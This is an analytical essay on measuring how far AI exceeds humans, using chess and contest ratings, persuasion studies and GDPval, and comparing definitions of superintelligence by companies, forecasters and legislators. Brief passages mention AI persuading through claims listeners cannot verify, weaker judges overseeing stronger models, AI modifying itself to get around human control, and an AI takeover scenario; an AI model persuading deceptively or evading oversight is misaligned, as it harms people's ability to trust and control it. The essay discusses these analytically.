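The best-known date for engines overtaking humans is 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then world champion. AI Impacts uses 2006 instead, because winning one match doesn't prove that Deep Blue had the higher rating. That year, the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish list, above both Kasparov's 2851, the human record at the time, and Carlsen's later record. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* puts the crossover in 2005, with the program Shredder 9 on a home computer.

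Chess engines kept improving at least as fast after they reached the human champion's level. They gained about 43 rating points a year from 1957 to 2006, and about 47 a year from then until July 2020. The human record doesn't seem to be a special point on the rating scale for engines.

Engines can therefore pass the champion many years before they double the champion's margin. The Swedish list still had no engine at 3650 in July 2020, so doubling the margin took more than fourteen years on that list. If Carlsen's current rating is the starting point, the bar is 3412, and engines reached it sooner, by 2019 at the latest.

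### What perfect play would score

Chess has a finite number of positions, so a perfect player is possible in principle. Tables give the correct result for practically every position with seven pieces or fewer. Nobody knows for certain what the result is from the starting position, but most experts expect a draw.

If they are right, the best engines may already be close to the highest rating that anyone could reach by playing against them. Suppose an engine played a perfect opponent from the normal starting position, lost one game in twenty and drew the rest. The opponent would score 52.5 percent, a rating lead of only 17 points. If the engine lost half its games and drew the rest, the lead would be 191 points.

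AI Impacts knows of no upper bound to chess performance, and the engine rating lists can't establish one, partly because their organisers try to avoid draws. Pohl starts games from positions that favour White, and each pair of engines plays both sides. Even so, 63 percent of his 27,000 games were drawn, and Black won only 40 games. A top engine at a clear disadvantage sometimes draws against an equally strong engine but almost never wins. Against grandmasters, Leela can win even when it is a knight down.

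A perfect player might do worse than Stockfish against people. In a drawn position, it would treat all moves that keep the draw as equally good, however hard they are for the opponent to answer. If it chose among them at random, it might draw with Carlsen in positions where Leela would have set him problems until he made a mistake. Ratings depend on results against actual opponents, so a player that makes no mistakes wouldn't necessarily have the highest rating.

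## Can chess-style ratings measure superhuman margins outside games?

Chess suits ratings unusually well. The same two players can meet hundreds of times, the rules settle who won, and results are normally transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Chess also has players at every level, so a chain of opponents links beginners to the champion, even though no beginner would ever beat him. Ratings for chatbots, lawyers or scientists need the same four things, and most fields lack at least one of them.

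Where the conditions hold, anyone can turn a result into a rating gap by running the Elo formula backwards. If one side scores a share $p$ of the points, its lead is

$$d = 400 \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

| Share of contests won | Rating lead |
|---|---|
| 60 percent | 70 |
| 70 percent | 147 |
| 90 percent | 382 |
| 99 percent | 798 |
| 99.9 percent | 1,200 |

Confirming a very large rating lead directly takes hundreds of games, but evaluators can instead add up the gaps in a chain of closer matches. If each of eleven players beats the next 70 percent of the time, the first is about 1,470 points above the last. However, errors accumulate along the chain. With 100 games per pair, each gap has a standard error of about 38 points, and the total has one of about 120.

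### Programming contests

Programming contests come closest to chess. On Codeforces, a website that holds them regularly, a rating of 1600 puts someone in the top 11 percent of active participants and a rating of 2400 in the top 1 percent, according to *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026). Problems have ratings too. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) explains that a contestant has a 50 percent chance of solving a problem whose rating equals their own. The problems therefore serve the same purpose as opponents in chess, and an AI can get a rating on the human scale without competing against people.

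*Solvita* (2026) instead inserts an AI's results into the standings of a human contest, then finds the rating at which a player would expect to finish in that place. This gives an estimate for one contest rather than an official Codeforces rating, and such estimates can vary widely. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that one model performed above 2600 in one round and below 1000 in another, where it solved nothing. A single rating for all 51 rounds it entered describes neither performance well.

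Neither method works above the best human. A problem's rating comes from the people who attempted it, so if nobody solved it, its difficulty could be anything above a certain level. An AI that finishes first has no finite rating under *Solvita*'s method, because the expected number of competitors finishing ahead is zero only for an infinitely strong player.

The best systems are now in that position. At the 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals, a new OpenAI system won both divisions, a year after an OpenAI model came second to Dębiak. In the algorithm division, where each problem has an exact solution, it solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). Beating all twelve finalists sets only a lower limit on the system's lead. If the twelve results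 were independent, we could be 95 percent confident that the system would beat a typical finalist at least 78 percent of the time, which is a lead of about 220 rating points. Even that estimate is too confident, because everyone faced the same five problems and the results therefore weren't independent.

The order of difficulty was also different for the machine than for humans. It solved problem C, which no human solved, in under an hour, but took about three hours to solve problem D, which at least one human solved. A system that gives each problem a single rating can't represent both orders.

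*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports another first place. The system scored 535.4 out of 600 on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, and the best human scored 498.27. The organisers didn't supervise the run or include it in the official ranking. The paper's general method writes up to 200 candidate programs, submits ten, and uses the feedback to write more, for up to five rounds. On the 2025 problems, where the gold-medal threshold was 438.3, one of the paper's models scored 304 with a single attempt at each problem and 502 with the full method. A programming rating therefore applies to a model with particular limits on computation and submissions, just as a chess engine's rating applies to a particular computer and time limit.

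### Persuasion

Persuaders rarely compete for the same person in the same conversation, so persuasion has no natural equivalent of a chess match. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares persuaders indirectly. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

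The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. These are effect sizes, not win rates, but Hackenburg and colleagues also counted people who switched from opposing a position to supporting it. The AI converted 48 percent of initial opponents, while the human groups, from ordinary people to debaters, converted 24 to 34 percent. The rating gap these results imply depends on what counts as a contest.

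| One contest is | AI's result | Equivalent lead |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent to convert, treated like a Codeforces problem | 48 percent, against 24 to 34 | 101 to 186 |
| One conversation each, won by whichever side alone converts its opponent | 57 to 62 percent, with draws as half | 49 to 85 |
| A comparison of average effects over a very large number of conversations | More than 99.9 percent | Over 1,200 |

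The last row uses Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate that a new persuader from any of the human groups would have less than a 0.1 percent chance of being more persuasive than the AI on average. All three rows describe the same experiments.

The AI's lead also shrinks with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were accurate, and listeners were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

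### Letting judges pick the winner

By late November, visitors to Arena (2026), a website that rates chatbots by votes on their answers, had cast 9.2 million votes on 427 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a rating of 1,527. The votes form an excellent chain of comparisons between chatbots, but the chain includes no people, so the ratings can't measure how far any chatbot is above a human.

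The ratings also probably understate the differences between chatbots. Granite 4.1 8B, a small model, has a rating of 1,305, so it should win about 22 percent of votes against the leader. It is hard to believe the small model gives the better answer that often. Many everyday questions are easy enough for both models to answer well, and the vote then depends on taste or chance.

Professional work is a harder test, and people can take part in it. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covers tasks from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation compare a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. Gizmodo reported that in the first results, the best model won or tied 47.6 percent of comparisons. If ties count as half a win, that model was at least 17 rating points behind the professionals.

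The results behind that average varied widely by occupation. According to *ORQA* (2026), the GDPval win rate was at least 50 percent against lawyers but below 25 percent against nurse practitioners, a gap of more than 190 rating points. The order was reversed on *ORQA*'s own questions, which test professional knowledge. Models averaged 82.8 percent on the nurse practitioners' questions and 42.2 percent on the lawyers', so whether they do better at law or at nursing depends on the kind of test.

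Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, runs GDPval tasks with AI judges and publishes Elo ratings. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, leads with 1866 in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. The June 2026 version put human experts at about 1000, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. The two ratings can't be compared, because Artificial Analysis (2026) has since re-anchored the scale by fixing one AI model's rating at 1600. The 866-point difference therefore doesn't show that Claude Opus 5.5 would win 99.3 percent of comparisons with professionals, which is what the same lead on a single scale would imply.

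A high rating doesn't guarantee acceptable work, either, because ratings compare contestants with each other, and they may all fall short of what a client needs. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested models on 70 realistic spreadsheet requests, each with its own list of criteria. The best model met every criterion in only 38.3 percent of attempts.

The judges themselves limit how large a lead can appear. Pairs of human experts agreed on only 71 percent of the GDPval comparisons they both graded. Suppose that one piece of work is always really better, and that each expert independently picks it with the same probability $q$. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

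$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.71$$

This gives a $q$ of about 0.82. Even a machine whose work was better every time would then win only 82 percent of comparisons, a lead of about 270 points. The model is crude, since experts would surely disagree less about a huge difference in quality. But they may not be able to recognize one that is beyond their understanding.

AI judges have the same weakness. Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists three judges, including Claude Opus 5, whose own best rating on the test is 1730. Claude Opus 5 helps grade Claude Opus 5.5, which should beat it about 69 percent of the time, based on their ratings. Using a weaker judge is defensible because judging a report is easier than writing one, but it becomes less reassuring as the contestants improve. Research on how people could oversee AI systems more capable than themselves also uses rating gaps,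 to estimate how often a weaker supervisor would succeed.

### Discoveries happen only once

Scientific discovery doesn't provide the repeated matches that chess-style ratings need. Once Zhang had proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other, no one else could be the first to prove it. The next open problem would be a different contest, and different people would be well placed to solve it. Two scientists could start on the same unsolved problem on the same day, but both might fail for thirty years, which would leave too few results to calculate a rating.

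OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's model has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. This is good evidence of ability, but it doesn't give a win rate, because the people who had failed to solve those problems worked at different times and with different tools.

Tests with known answers can be repeated, but their scores can't go above 100 percent. OpenAI reports that the same model scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a computer security test. On a test of 50 equally hard problems, rated like those on Codeforces, a machine that solved 48 would be rated 552 points above the problems, and one that solved 49 would be rated 676 points above them. A machine that solved all 50 would have no finite rating, even if it had nearly missed one.

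### Why 400 points can mean different things

A 400-point lead always means an expected score of 91 percent, but the amount of skill behind it depends on how much luck affects results. Suppose each side's performance is its skill plus normally distributed luck. A 400-point lead then requires a skill advantage of about 1.9 standard deviations of luck. If that standard deviation is twice as large in one field as in another, the same lead requires twice the skill advantage.

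Longer contests reduce the role of luck, so they widen the rating gap between the same two contestants. A side that wins 60 percent of single rounds has a lead of 70 points. In best-of-101 matches, the same side wins about 98 percent of the time, which gives it a lead of about 675 points. This is also why the persuasion experiments could give both 50 points and more than 1,200.

In some contests, a 400-point Elo lead is impossible. If a coin toss decides a fifth of all games, a perfect player scores at most 90 percent against a complete beginner, which is a lead of 382 points. Suppose A scores 80 percent against B, and B scores 80 percent against C. Elo adds the two leads and predicts that A will score 94 percent against C, which is above the 90 percent limit. The leads don't add up, although the players have a consistent order. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations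 of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, prove that Elo can fail in this general way even in some very simple transitive games.

Cycles are worse, because they leave no consistent order to find. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75 percent of the time. If all three play each other equally often, they get equal ratings. If A and C never meet, A ends up 382 points above C, an opponent it would usually lose to. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that ratings still settle when there are cycles, but at values that depend on who plays whom. Cycles seem likely in professional work, where one system may write better, another calculate better and a third make fewer mistakes, and different judges notice different things.

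Even without cycles, a single number can hide a trade-off. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) found it tied for first place in coding but scored about 45 points below OpenAI's previous model on GDPval tasks. It took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for the older model, so the lower score may reflect less effort rather than less ability.

### Days, money and people

An alternative to ratings is to ask how long humans would need to match the machine. Stockfish's developers made the reverse estimate, that their engine could match the champion with a thousandth of his time. For the other AtCoder division, which had an open-ended optimisation problem, Dębiak guessed that humans would need at least a few more days to equal the AI's score. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) adds that he considered the number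 hard to predict. Future contest organisers could measure this time by letting the humans continue after the deadline and recording when the best of them caught up.

Unlike rating points, days mean the same thing in every field. A time measure also still works when both sides get full marks, because one can get there sooner. ARC Prize, which runs a test built from unfamiliar puzzle games, similarly counts actions. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels, although the median tester is much easier to beat than the best one. One weakness of a time measure is that humans might never match the machine on some tasks, however long they had.

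Comparing an AI with experts on cost can give a very different result from comparing them by rating. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) credits an AI with the value of a piece of work only if a judge rates it at least as good as an expert's, and counts the cost and energy of every attempt against it. Say a system reaches that standard half the time, at $5 an attempt, and the expert charges $500. The system's quality rating might be no higher than the expert's, but each acceptable piece of work would cost $10 on average, a fiftieth of the expert's price, provided that somebody can cheaply pick out the acceptable half.

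The number of people needed is more useful for choosing between baselines, because it connects the best individual with the organisation. It is easy to work out when contributions add up. In another of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. An AI raised 21.3 pence more per conversation than an unrelated chat did, and professional canvassers raised 6.6 pence more. If one copy of the AI held as many conversations as one canvasser, it would therefore raise as much extra money as about 3.2 canvassers, each talking to different people.

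The debaters' case is less clear. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Most of its lead therefore seems to come from writing more, about 294 words per reply compared with the debaters' 54. Six debaters typing at once could produce as many words, but nobody has tested whether they could combine them into one coherent argument.

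We know almost nothing about how many finalists it would take to solve AtCoder's problem C. If each finalist had an independent 5 percent chance of solving it, 14 of them would have about an even chance that at least one succeeded. With a 1 percent chance each, it would take 69. None of the twelve finalists solved it, which is consistent with either rate and also with a problem that no number of finalists could solve in the time allowed.

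A rating gap can be converted into a number of people where success depends largely on luck. On problems that the machine solves half the time, a person rated 400 points below it succeeds about 9 percent of the time. If people's attempts are independent and anyone can recognise a correct solution, seven such people together match the machine. It takes 70 people if each is rated 800 points below the machine, and about 690 if the gap is 1,200 points.

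By the same calculation, a machine would need a lead of about 1,850 points over one expert to match 30,000 experts who each make one attempt. That is almost twice the largest estimate of Stockfish's lead over Carlsen. Real experts share methods and fail on the same problems, which would lower the figure. But they also build on each other's work for years, and that would raise it, perhaps by a lot.

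## Which human baseline do AI companies, forecasters and lawmakers use?

A machine that beats the best expert may still be far behind a group of 30,000 experts, so what a claim about superintelligence means depends on which comparison its author intends. Some AI companies, forecasters and lawmakers compare machines with individuals and some with groups, but many write only "humans". Researchers at Google DeepMind have used two baselines in three years.

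### Google DeepMind's two definitions

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed a scale that rates an AI system by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who had helped to popularise the term AGI, was one of its eight authors. He had described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. The paper points out that this leaves open "which people?" and uses percentiles to answer the question.

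| Level | How well the system performs |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | As well as an unskilled human, or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | At least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least as well as the 90th percentile |
| 4. Exceptional | At least as well as the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100 percent of humans |

A system that reaches level 5 across a wide range of non-physical tasks is an ASI. Percentiles compare a machine with individual people, not with groups. Morris and colleagues also write that an ASI would work at a level "no human can match". They put AlphaFold at level 5 for its single task because it predicts the shapes of proteins better than the world's top scientists. They don't ask whether it also beats a large laboratory of those scientists.

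The percentiles refer to a sample of adults who have the relevant skill, so examiners would compare a system's written English only with that of people fluent in English. If "100 percent" also meant 100 percent of a sample, the bar for the top level would be surprisingly low. Suppose a million people have a skill, their ability is normally distributed, and the examiners test 1,000 of them. About 600 of the million would score above the expected top score in the sample. But the comparison with the world's top scientists suggests that Morris and colleagues mean everyone when they write "100 percent".

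They also count abilities that no human has, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. If nobody can do a task, a machine that can do it beats every individual and every group, so the choice of baseline matters only for tasks that people can already do to some extent.

In the 2026 DeepMind report, Genewein and colleagues write that their ASI is similar to the final level of the 2023 scale, "but outperforming large groups of experts instead of individual experts". Legg and Allan Dafoe co-wrote both the 2023 scale and this report. The groups would contain tens of thousands of well-coordinated people, and an ASI should also finish the same work in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

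They chose the high bar so that nobody has to decide whether a system is one AI or a million. Any system that clears the bar makes that decision unnecessary, but it is still needed for systems that beat every individual and not the group. There may be many of those before the first ASI on this definition.

Genewein and colleagues kept AGI at level 2 of the 2023 scale, so the gap between AGI and ASI grew only because they raised the threshold for ASI. A system slightly better than the leading expert in nearly every field would have been an ASI on the 2023 scale, but under the 2026 definition it falls in an unnamed range between AGI and ASI.

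The two papers also differ on which tools the humans in a test may use. Morris and colleagues leave this open but suggest it depends on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is what the car would replace. The 2026 report limits the humans to technology available in 2010. The first approach is better for deciding whether to use a machine now, while the second keeps the standard fixed over time.

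The later definition hasn't formally replaced the earlier one. Morris and colleagues revised their paper in September 2025 and renamed level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional", but left the top level unchanged. Both documents are research papers by named authors, so "ASI as DeepMind defines it" is ambiguous without a year.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

In a 2025 interview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he expected AI to make scientific discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own". He said that this would "start to feel like something we could properly call superintelligence" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*).

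"On their own" could mean one scientist without colleagues or all scientists without AI. The second reading is more natural, and it makes the baseline very high, because the machine has to do something that all scientists together can't. But it has to do this only in science, and perhaps only a few times, so a machine that was hopeless at law and management could still qualify.

It would also be hard to know whether a discovery had met this condition. If an AI solves a problem that has been open for decades, people might still have solved it a year later. Altman was describing a feeling in an interview rather than setting a threshold, so it would be unfair to hold him to his exact words.

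OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI, not superintelligence, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't specify which humans. Morris and colleagues think this definition best matches level 4 on their scale, which would put OpenAI's AGI two levels above DeepMind's.

OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly defined AGI without a human baseline, as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) mentions these reports and rejects the approach because a narrow technology, such as the iPhone, can also earn billions.

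Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He describes a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, which is an individual baseline. But he also expects its owners to run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and calls the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

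The model and the "country" need different baselines. A single copy of the model could pass the 2023 DeepMind test. Whether a million copies would also outperform a large organisation depends on how well the work divides and how well the copies cooperate, and the phrase "country of geniuses" doesn't specify either.

### Forecasters and researchers

Forecasters mostly use individual humans as the baseline. The AI Futures Project compares its ASI with the best humans, and Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire for AI experts refers to "every human". "Every" is clearer than "all" because it can only refer to people one at a time.

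Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of one well-educated adult. They explicitly rule out using "a superhuman aggregate" of everything that all well-educated people know and can do as the baseline. For superintelligence, they repeat Bostrom's 2014 sentence about greatly exceeding "humans" without saying whether that means individuals or the aggregate.

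Their test couldn't settle the question anyway, because its scale stops at 100 percent, the score that signifies AGI. The test covers ten kinds of ability, such as reasoning, memory and mathematics, each worth 10 percent of the total. A machine that equals a very proficient adult in all ten would score 100 percent, and so would a machine that outperforms every university on Earth. GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent.

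The omission is understandable because the paper is about AGI and mentions superintelligence only in a list of related concepts. But its 33 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, so people may well use its wording more widely than the authors intended.

### Does "all humans" mean each or together?

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it describes as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

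The word "all" can refer to each member of a group or to the group as a whole. "All the passengers are younger than the pilot" is about each passenger, while "All the passengers are too heavy for the lift" is probably about their total weight. A machine that outperforms all humans could likewise be better than each person or better than everyone working together. DeepMind's "100 percent of humans" would be ambiguous in the same way if Morris and colleagues hadn't explained it.

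The "each" reading makes the best individual the baseline, while the "together" reading makes it all of humanity and leaves open whether to measure humanity by total work, best effort or a contest.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a founder of the institute, explicitly compares AI with a group in *Keep the Future Human* (2023, since revised). The essay defines superintelligence as AI that far surpasses human capabilities across all domains, "outperforming collective human expertise". This is at most weak evidence that the statement also means everyone together, because one founder's essay doesn't settle the meaning of a document that many people signed.

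"Collective human expertise" is vague too, since it could mean the experts in one field or every expert alive. Aguirre is clearer when he describes a "bare baseline" for a superintelligence as many AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, that run at 100 times human speed and coordinate extremely well. If a superintelligence is a society of machines, it makes sense to compare it with a society of people.

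Aguirre also distrusts the phrase "human level". He argues in Keep the Future Human that people differ so much at any kind of cognitive work that no such level exists. He adds that an AI may have a different mix of strengths from a person, so that it will be far better than people at some things while still worse at others. Both points seem right, and they also apply to defining superintelligence as "above human level", because that definition assumes there is a human level to exceed.

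Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, use both baselines under separate names. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), a page on the book's website, defines "superhuman" AI as clearly better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems and working out what is true. Such an AI may be only mildly smarter than they are, and they may still beat it at a few tasks. The page defines a superintelligence as an AI that "vastly outstrips human intelligence", so that neither individuals nor real-world groups can compete with it in any practically important domain.

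"Real-world" means that the machine is compared with organisations as they are, with their delays and internal disputes, rather than with an ideal organisation like DeepMind's. But the word doesn't limit their size, and they can use whatever tools exist at the time.

After drawing this distinction, Yudkowsky and Soares mostly use the two words interchangeably. They say their definitions are very rough but good enough for the book's purposes. The distinction matters mainly in their story of an AI takeover, where the AIs start out only slightly smarter than people. It helps them show that an AI doesn't have to be a superintelligence to cause human extinction.

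For a campaign to prohibit superintelligence, the "each" reading seems safer. Under the "together" reading, a company could build a machine better than every living expert and run a million copies of it without breaking the prohibition, as long as humanity combined could still do better. Anyone who agrees with Karnofsky that a large number of human-level AIs could defeat humanity would want the prohibition to apply much earlier. A supporter who fears only a single godlike machine might prefer the higher threshold but can sign the same statement.

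### Bills that define superintelligence

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate. To count as an artificial superintelligence under this bill, an AI must have three characteristics, or be easy to modify so that it has them:

- It can operate autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended environments and with broad goals.
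- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
- It can potentially change its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

The second condition doesn't specify which humans a machine must match, and it doesn't require the machine to exceed them. It closely resembles Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, which must "match or exceed" a well-educated adult. If the bill's "human" is an ordinary person, its performance test for superintelligence is about as demanding as DeepMind's for AGI. The other two conditions narrow the definition, but they concern autonomy and control rather than how clever the machine is.

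The bill's vague definition of superintelligence wouldn't cause anyone to break the law, because the bill's duties fall on developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, a number engineers can calculate. These developers would have to take part in a federal testing programme or pay at least $1 million a day. The definition only helps determine what the programme studies and what it reports to Congress, including options as drastic as nationalisation.

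The definition matters much more in a later bill that would ban superintelligence outright. On 3 September 2026, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced "forthcoming" legislation from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text wasn't public yet. A summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counted an AI as a superintelligence if its capabilities "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks".

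This wording might have covered products already on sale. Genewein and colleagues write that current models are superhuman in many respects, and "a broad range" needn't mean a majority. According to the summary, a new federal agency would also have supervised the destruction of any artificial superintelligence.

The definition was narrower when the two lawmakers unveiled the bill on 23 September. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes it as saying that a superintelligence now "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Matching people is no longer enough, and strength in many areas probably isn't either. The bill still doesn't specify which people a superintelligence must exceed.

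A system that outperforms 98 percent of adults in most domains exceeds human performance if "human" means a typical adult, but not if it means the best expert in each field, who may be more than 4 standard deviations higher. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), violations of the bill could bring up to 20 years in prison in some cases. If the bill became law without further detail, a judge might have to choose between these readings. It is unlikely to pass soon in a Republican-controlled Congress.

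The bill also counts an AI as a superintelligence, whether or not it meets the first test, if it is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, "including by overthrowing the federal government". This second test resembles the contest reading of the all-of-humanity baseline, but the bar may be lower in practice because overthrowing one government is easier than defeating everyone on Earth. The second test would cover a large population of coordinated, human-level AIs, which might not meet the first, so it fits the bill's purpose better than any comparison of intelligence.

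Donald Trump has made the word "superintelligence" harder to interpret. In a speech to the United Nations the day before Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, he said he had told his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, because "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Common Dreams comments that he was apparently unaware the word already had a specific meaning. A week after the speech, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on "super intelligence". Because of his instruction, readers can't tell from the title whether the accord concerns machines beyond the human level or AI in general.

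### The definitions side by side

The table lists the newest wording first. It includes *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, whose top level requires an AI to beat ensembles of experts.

| Who and when | Wording | Which humans | Margin | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar, 23 September 2026 | "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities" | Not stated | Any lead | Most domains |
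| Sanders and Casar, 3 September 2026 | "match or exceed human cognitive performance" | Not stated | None | A broad range |
| Genewein and colleagues (Google DeepMind), 2026 | "exceeds the performance of large human-expert collectives" | Groups | A reliable lead, in perhaps a tenth of the time | Virtually all |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | "much better than the best humans" | Individuals | Twice the best humans' lead over the median professional | Virtually all cognitive tasks |
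| *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, 2025 | "surpasses expert ensembles" | Groups | Statistically significant | Every family of tasks tested |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | "significantly outperform all humans" | Each or together | "Significantly" | Essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" | Not stated | "Greatly" | Virtually all domains of interest |
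| Hawley and Blumenthal, September 2025 | "match or exceed human cognitive performance" | Not stated | None | Most domains or tasks |
| Altman (OpenAI), 2025 | "discoveries that humans cannot make on their own" | Not stated | Beyond what humans can do | Science |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | "vastly outstrips human intelligence" | Individuals and real-world groups | "Vastly" | Every practically important domain |
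| Amodei (Anthropic), 2024, on "powerful AI" | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner | Individuals, for each copy | Any lead | Most relevant fields |
| *Keep the Future Human*, 2023, later revised | "outperforming collective human expertise" | Groups | "Far" | All domains |
| Morris and colleagues (Google DeepMind), 2023 | "outperforms 100% of humans" | Individuals | Any lead | A wide range of non-physical tasks |
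| Müller and Bostrom, 2016 | "greatly surpasses the performance of every human" | Individuals | "Greatly" | Most professions |

If the two versions of the Sanders–Casar bill count as one text, four of the thirteen texts compare the machine with individuals, four compare it with groups or require it to beat both, and five leave the question open. These are prominent or instructive examples, not a random sample, so the exact split means little. The five that leave it open are two bills, a campaign statement, an interview and a passing definition in a paper about something else. Authors who use "superintelligence" in a forecast or a scale usually specify which humans it must exceed, while those who address the public or Congress usually don't.

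The texts with a group baseline are also somewhat newer. Three of the four date from 2025 or 2026, and the fourth has changed since 2023. The four with an individual baseline date from 2016, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The difference may reflect a growing habit of thinking of an AI as many copies rather than one machine, but with so few texts it could also be chance.

Only Genewein and colleagues say how large a group a superintelligence must beat, so two authors who both use groups as the baseline could mean group sizes that differ by a factor of thousands.

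Suppose a company builds a system that is slightly better than the top expert in virtually every field. It is an ASI on DeepMind's 2023 scale, and each copy fits the intelligence part of Amodei's description. It also meets the performance tests in both bills if "human" means an individual. The AI Futures Project would say its lead is too small. Yudkowsky and Soares would call it superhuman but not superintelligent. It wouldn't be an ASI on DeepMind's 2026 definition unless its copies could together outperform tens of thousands of experts.

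## What dates do forecasters give when they date both bars?

Most forecasters date only one bar. Amodei, for instance, expects AI to beat humans "in almost everything" by 2027, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. If someone else says that AI will exceed all of humanity in 2040, we can't learn much about the bars from the thirteen-year gap, because one forecaster may be more optimistic than the other. A few people have dated both a lower and a higher bar, so the same person's optimism affects both dates.

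### Elon Musk's two dates

In an April 2024 interview, Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", meaning the end of 2025. He expected it to pass a higher bar within five years, so by about April 2029. Chris Morris's *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (2024) describes that bar as AI that is smarter than every human on Earth. PYMNTS's *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence by 2026, Sparking Debate* quotes Musk as saying that the "total amount of sentient compute" would exceed all humans. That sounds like the total-work reading of "all of humanity combined", since it concerns how much machines think rather than how well.

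Musk gave new dates at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, saying that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year and smarter than "all of humanity collectively" by 2030 or 2031. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Predicts AI Will Outpace Human Intelligence by 2026* also has the phrase "no later than next year" in the same sentence as the higher bar, humanity as a whole, but the phrase makes sense only as a limit on the lower bar, any individual human.

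| Bar | Date given in April 2024 | Date given in January 2026 | Slipped by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | 1 year, or 2 at most |
| Smarter than all humans combined | About April 2029 | 2030 or 2031 ("call it 5 years from now") | About 21 months |

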